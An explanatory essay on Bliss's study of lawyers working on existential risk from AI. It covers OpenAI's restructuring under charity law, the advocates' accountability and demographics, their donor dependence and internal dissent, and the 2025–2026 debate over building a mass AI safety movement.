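Lawyers have considerable influence over how AI companies govern themselves, a subject Bliss's 2024 article does not discuss. They write the documents that determine who appoints a company's directors, what those directors must consider, and who can stop a product's release.

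The restructuring of OpenAI shows how important this can be. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits everybody, and later raised money through a business that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure that would have ended this control. A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, so the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object. In April 2025 law professors joined former employees and others in an open letter urging them to object.

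OpenAI announced the next month that the non-profit would stay in control. In October 2025 it completed a revised plan that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The two attorneys general did not block this plan, but they first obtained safety commitments, including that a safety committee of the non-profit would have the power to halt the release of a model.

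These officials relied on ordinary charity law and did not need a new AI statute. The approach has limits, because most AI companies are not controlled by a charity. Even at OpenAI, the non-profit and the business began with almost the same directors, so those directors would have to be willing to overrule their own company.

Where no such legal power exists, lawyers can still try persuasion. Neitz hopes to convince companies that safe AI is in their own legal and ethical interest. That will be hardest when a delay would let a competitor get ahead. California's protection for employees who report dangers may be more useful then, because it does not depend on the company's agreement.

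## What are the risks of a small community shaping AI law?

Lawyers who advise on AI legislation help set rules for people who never hired them. Most public interest lawyers do this to some extent, but the existential advocates also want to protect people not yet born. They come from a small community whose members have similar backgrounds and rely on a few large donors. Bliss treats this as an accountability problem, and many of the advocates he studied worried about it too.

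### Who can correct the advocates?

A living client can correct a lawyer by changing the instructions or hiring another lawyer. The client in a lawsuit about AI risk would still have these powers, even if the lawyer cared more about the wider cause. American rules of professional conduct deal mainly with duties to clients. They contain little about duties to the public beyond introductory language that calls the lawyer a "public citizen".

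Future generations have none of a client's powers, and some advocates doubted they could claim to represent future generations at all. Representation implies a relationship of trust, which is hard to have with somebody who can't communicate. Many participants also hope to protect future animals, and possibly conscious AI systems, whose wishes are even harder to guess.

Some participants said future people would at least want their basic needs met, including survival and a minimum of well-being. Others wanted to keep options open, because values have changed so much over the centuries that a choice we admire now may look terrible later. Both principles support preventing extinction, but they are much less help in judging an actual bill. A strict licensing system, for example, might make a catastrophe less likely but give a few companies power that later governments would struggle to take back,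 so someone who accepted both principles could reasonably vote for or against it.

At a Legal Priorities Project (LPP) meeting where Bliss was suggesting names for the group's approach, one participant proposed another answer, "internal accountability". Advocates who can't hear from their constituents would hold themselves to the integrity of their own moral reasoning and to their commitment to doing the most good. The weakness is that they would be judging themselves, with help mainly from colleagues who share many of their assumptions.

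Some participants feared that representing such a distant constituency would leave them answerable to nobody and free to serve their own interests. This was one reason they compared the $5,000 cost of an event with the life of a child. The comparison discourages waste, but the advocates make it themselves, and the child's parents have no say in whether the event goes ahead.

The advocates also disagreed about how much to listen to living people. One thought it could be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of "present humans", who tend to neglect unlikely disasters and distant generations. Most wanted to be accountable to the living as well, and they often discussed how a catastrophe would hurt some people much more than others. Voters do often neglect the long term, but an advocate who believes this can dismiss any objection as bias, and only living people can object.

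Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed citizens' panels with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. Panel members would still be guessing what future people want, but advocates would have to persuade people outside their own community.

### Who the advocates are

Bliss describes the community as disproportionately white, male, educated at elite universities and from richer countries. LPP was more international than most of the field. The dozen or so people at its staff meetings had nationalities and legal training from Africa, Australia, Europe and the Americas.

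Bliss gives no separate figures for the lawyers, so the closest evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists in general. He cites the 2019 survey. Later surveys include Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and the newest, from 2024, which had 2,078 respondents.

| Survey year | Men | White, as first published | White, with every year sorted the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 71% | 87% | 80.5% |
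| 2020 | 71% | 76% | 81.5% |
| 2024 | 69% | 75% | 75% |

The white share of survey respondents fell after 2020, and the share of men hardly changed. The published figures also show a sharper fall in the white share between 2019 and 2020, but that probably reflects a change in how the surveyors sorted the answers, because it disappears when they sort every year's answers the same way. Nobody knows how well the people who answer these surveys represent the movement.

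In the 2024 survey, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left and 4.5 per cent leaned right. A community with so few conservatives may misjudge what US Republican lawmakers will accept.

Bliss suggests that privilege may help explain the community's priorities, because people who have experienced little injustice may find it easier to look past present suffering to the far future and to set emotion aside. He notes that effective altruists still gave more money to global health and poverty than to any other cause.

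Advocates' backgrounds matter most when lawmakers decide which harms to deal with first. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, points out that the field includes few of the people whom AI already harms. Its examples include women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who are paid very little to view traumatic material. These people might well ask for different laws from those a specialist in extinction risk would draft.

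A similar disagreement exists between countries. Participants told Bliss that some diplomats from the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, were reluctant to support proposals on existential risk. According to the participants, the diplomats thought the subject drew attention away from their people's current problems, and they distrusted the rich countries where the theories about it began. Bliss does not quote the diplomats.

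LPP responded by supporting fellowships and new groups in the Global South, and participants hoped that leadership of the movement might eventually shift there. Whether this makes the movement more accountable depends on what the new members can change. The Nairobi fellowship changed its students' priorities, but Bliss does not report that LPP revised its own in response to the students' early doubts.

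### Dependence on a few donors

Bliss estimates that effective altruism still had more than $10 billion in committed funding after the losses of 2022. Much of the money for AI safety came from a few people in technology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and other work in the field.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022 showed how risky this dependence was. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a court later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud, had pledged much of a fortune once valued at $29 billion to reducing existential risk. Funding fell steeply, partly because other donors had also lost money. Many journalists and academics began to ridicule existential risk as a billionaire's fantasy, or as publicity for his business.

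Bliss thinks these critics had a "very shallow and deeply inaccurate view" of the community. The fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But one donor's crimes deprived the whole field, including lawyers who had nothing to do with him, of money and public trust.

Donors can also influence the law without giving anybody instructions. They decide which organisations can afford to hire, so a lawyer whose ideas appeal to no donor may never get to work on them. Bliss reports no case in which a donor dictated a legal position, but he studied how the advocates think and work and did not trace their funding.

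The source of the money also affects whether officials listen. Anton Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that senior officials in the Trump administration were watching how money flowed through the field and readily dismissed advice they could link to its major funders. If such an official suspects that a lawyer is speaking for a donor, the lawyer will gain little by claiming to represent future generations.

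### How free is the dissent?

Open disagreement inside the community could make up for some of these weaknesses. Bliss found a lot of disagreement at LPP, and some organisations in the field offered prizes for the best criticism of their conclusions. One LPP researcher, hired to work on "advancing longtermism", took this to include looking for arguments against it.

Other observers are more critical. Bliss cites *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, for the criticism that the community is unreceptive to certain objections, including doubts about its method and the priority it gives to AI. He also mentions the claim that the community has become a monoculture, even though it says it welcomes criticism.

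Both accounts could be accurate. Colleagues may argue freely about which project to choose, while people who reject the whole method leave or never apply. An ethnographer in LPP's meetings would hear the arguments about projects and could easily miss the objections to the method. One participant also worried that the group might be "too nice", and that members kept objections to themselves to avoid seeming unfriendly.

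Bliss's closeness to the group makes it harder to choose between these accounts. He presented early findings to LPP several times and invited participants to comment on a draft. This probably helped him correct mistakes, but it also gave participants some influence over how he described them. He gives the critics one short paragraph before returning to his own impression.

Some independent evidence comes from AI safety experts, though they are not the lawyers Bliss studied. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected, and deeper divisions than an outsider might assume. Transformer describes a survey from the same year in which 17 experts discussed the community's mistakes. One of their main complaints was that it was "too insular". The researcher Richard Ngo, one of the 17, said that outsiders would find it hard to trust the field's stated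 motives when these led to "the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking".

The experts may disagree a great deal with one another while the public takes no part in the discussion. Elected officials could provide an outside check, since voters can remove them, but some advocates weaken that check by playing down their uncertainty to policymakers.

### Should the community become a mass movement?

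The scholars who recommend integrated advocacy favour a broad movement. Bliss's central dilemma is that the methods that build one are nearly the opposite of this community's norms.

Sociologists use the term "mobilizing frames" for ways of presenting an issue that draw many people into a movement, for example by appealing to shared identity, anger or certainty. One participant who had protested for criminal justice reform remembered "certainty and a sense of belonging and having a clear enemy". The existential advocates have no clear enemy, and they distrust certainty and strong group loyalty. Cullen O'Keefe, one of LPP's founders, once suggested that longtermism might have a flag but worried that a flag could encourage "ideological loyalty".

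Bliss imagines that the advocates could use such frames by presenting themselves as a youth movement, with walkouts and sit-ins like those over climate change. They could also try to frighten people, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of small drones kill people. Most participants disliked this approach because they generally distrusted strong emotion, and they tended to worry that a broad campaign would turn existential risk into a political fight.

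The community has reasonable grounds for staying small. Campaigns for racial equality and same-sex marriage had to change how millions of people treated one another, so winning over the public was part of the goal. Existential risk from AI depends much less on everyday behaviour, and it is hard to get large numbers of people to protest against something that will probably not happen. But the public will still have to live with whatever laws the advocates help to write.

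### What Bliss recommends

Bliss says the movement should continue to diversify, and would probably benefit from members who face injustice now or live in conditions that resemble the permanent dystopias its scholars write about. He expects its culture will "likely need to adapt and compromise" as it grows and takes more direct legal action. He also thinks keeping a core of advocates who are "relatively uncompromising" about the priorities methodology could be vital to its success.

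Bliss asks whether the advocates should recruit as widely as possible for their movement or concentrate on connecting experts with powerful officials, and he leaves the answer to further research. But he thinks considerable public involvement is now unavoidable.

His advice also leaves open who would make the decisions. If the core still makes them, new members make the community larger but cannot correct the core. If new members can overrule the core, they may abandon the method that Bliss wants to protect.

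Bliss's curriculum vitae lists a 2025 chapter on how the AI safety movement has developed, "From Fringe to Frontlines", which Wiley published in the collection *Contemporary Social Issues and Movements*. The collection's editors include Doug McAdam and David Snow, whose research on identity and mobilizing frames Bliss used in his 2024 article. His forthcoming book is titled *The Maybe?! Movement: AI and the Politics of Deep Uncertainty*.

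### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Since Bliss's article appeared, more AI safety groups have tried to win over the public. Leicht argued in September 2025 that this would do more harm than good. One of his main reasons is that useful policies change quickly as the technology changes, while movements find it hard to drop a demand. A movement built around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would already have been out of date. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, whereas road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits and check whether fewer people die.

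Leicht therefore expects other causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, to take over a broad movement. He also fears that organised campaigning would discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, partly, he thinks, because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If officials learn that safety donors paid to create a movement, they may dismiss even spontaneous opposition as artificial.

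These arguments are strong against a movement that insiders design and finance, but weaker as a defence of relying on experts, because governments can easily undo what experts have won. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) cites President Biden's executive order, which was revoked, and the European Union's AI Act, which the EU was preparing to weaken and delay.

Transformer's 2026 article argues for a wider movement. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told the publication that Congress is bound to deal with AI and that organised groups of voters will influence what it does. The article cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. On this view, too few people will campaign about extinction alone, so advocates need allies who care more about jobs, surveillance or children.

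The AI industry has also raised money to influence the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, was set up to support candidates who favour its agenda and oppose those who do not. By April 2026, it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million. Expert advice alone is a weak response to spending on that scale, which strengthens McCoy's argument for allies who can bring votes.

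But a public campaign does not automatically make the community more representative. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. According to Transformer, most were men and nearly all were white. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". This fits what Bliss found among the lawyers.

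Protest movements also cannot control everybody who shares their fears. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned that extreme acts would damage moderate organisations, especially those that share donors with protest groups. Transformer argues instead that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, though one attack is too little evidence to decide between these views.

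Other groups have tried to reach the public through online video. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid popular YouTube creators to cover AI risk. One of these videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which is very different from the careful uncertainty that Bliss observed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. These views show only that people watched, and viewers have no say in what ControlAI asks governments to do.

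Leicht prefers narrow organisations that represent a particular group, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. He praises Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. McCoy wants to bring such groups together in a coalition, while Leicht wants them to stay separate from the AI safety movement. Under either plan, lawyers would need the support of people with their own concerns. A union or a parents' group could correct the lawyers by refusing to back a bill it dislikes, which future generations cannot do.
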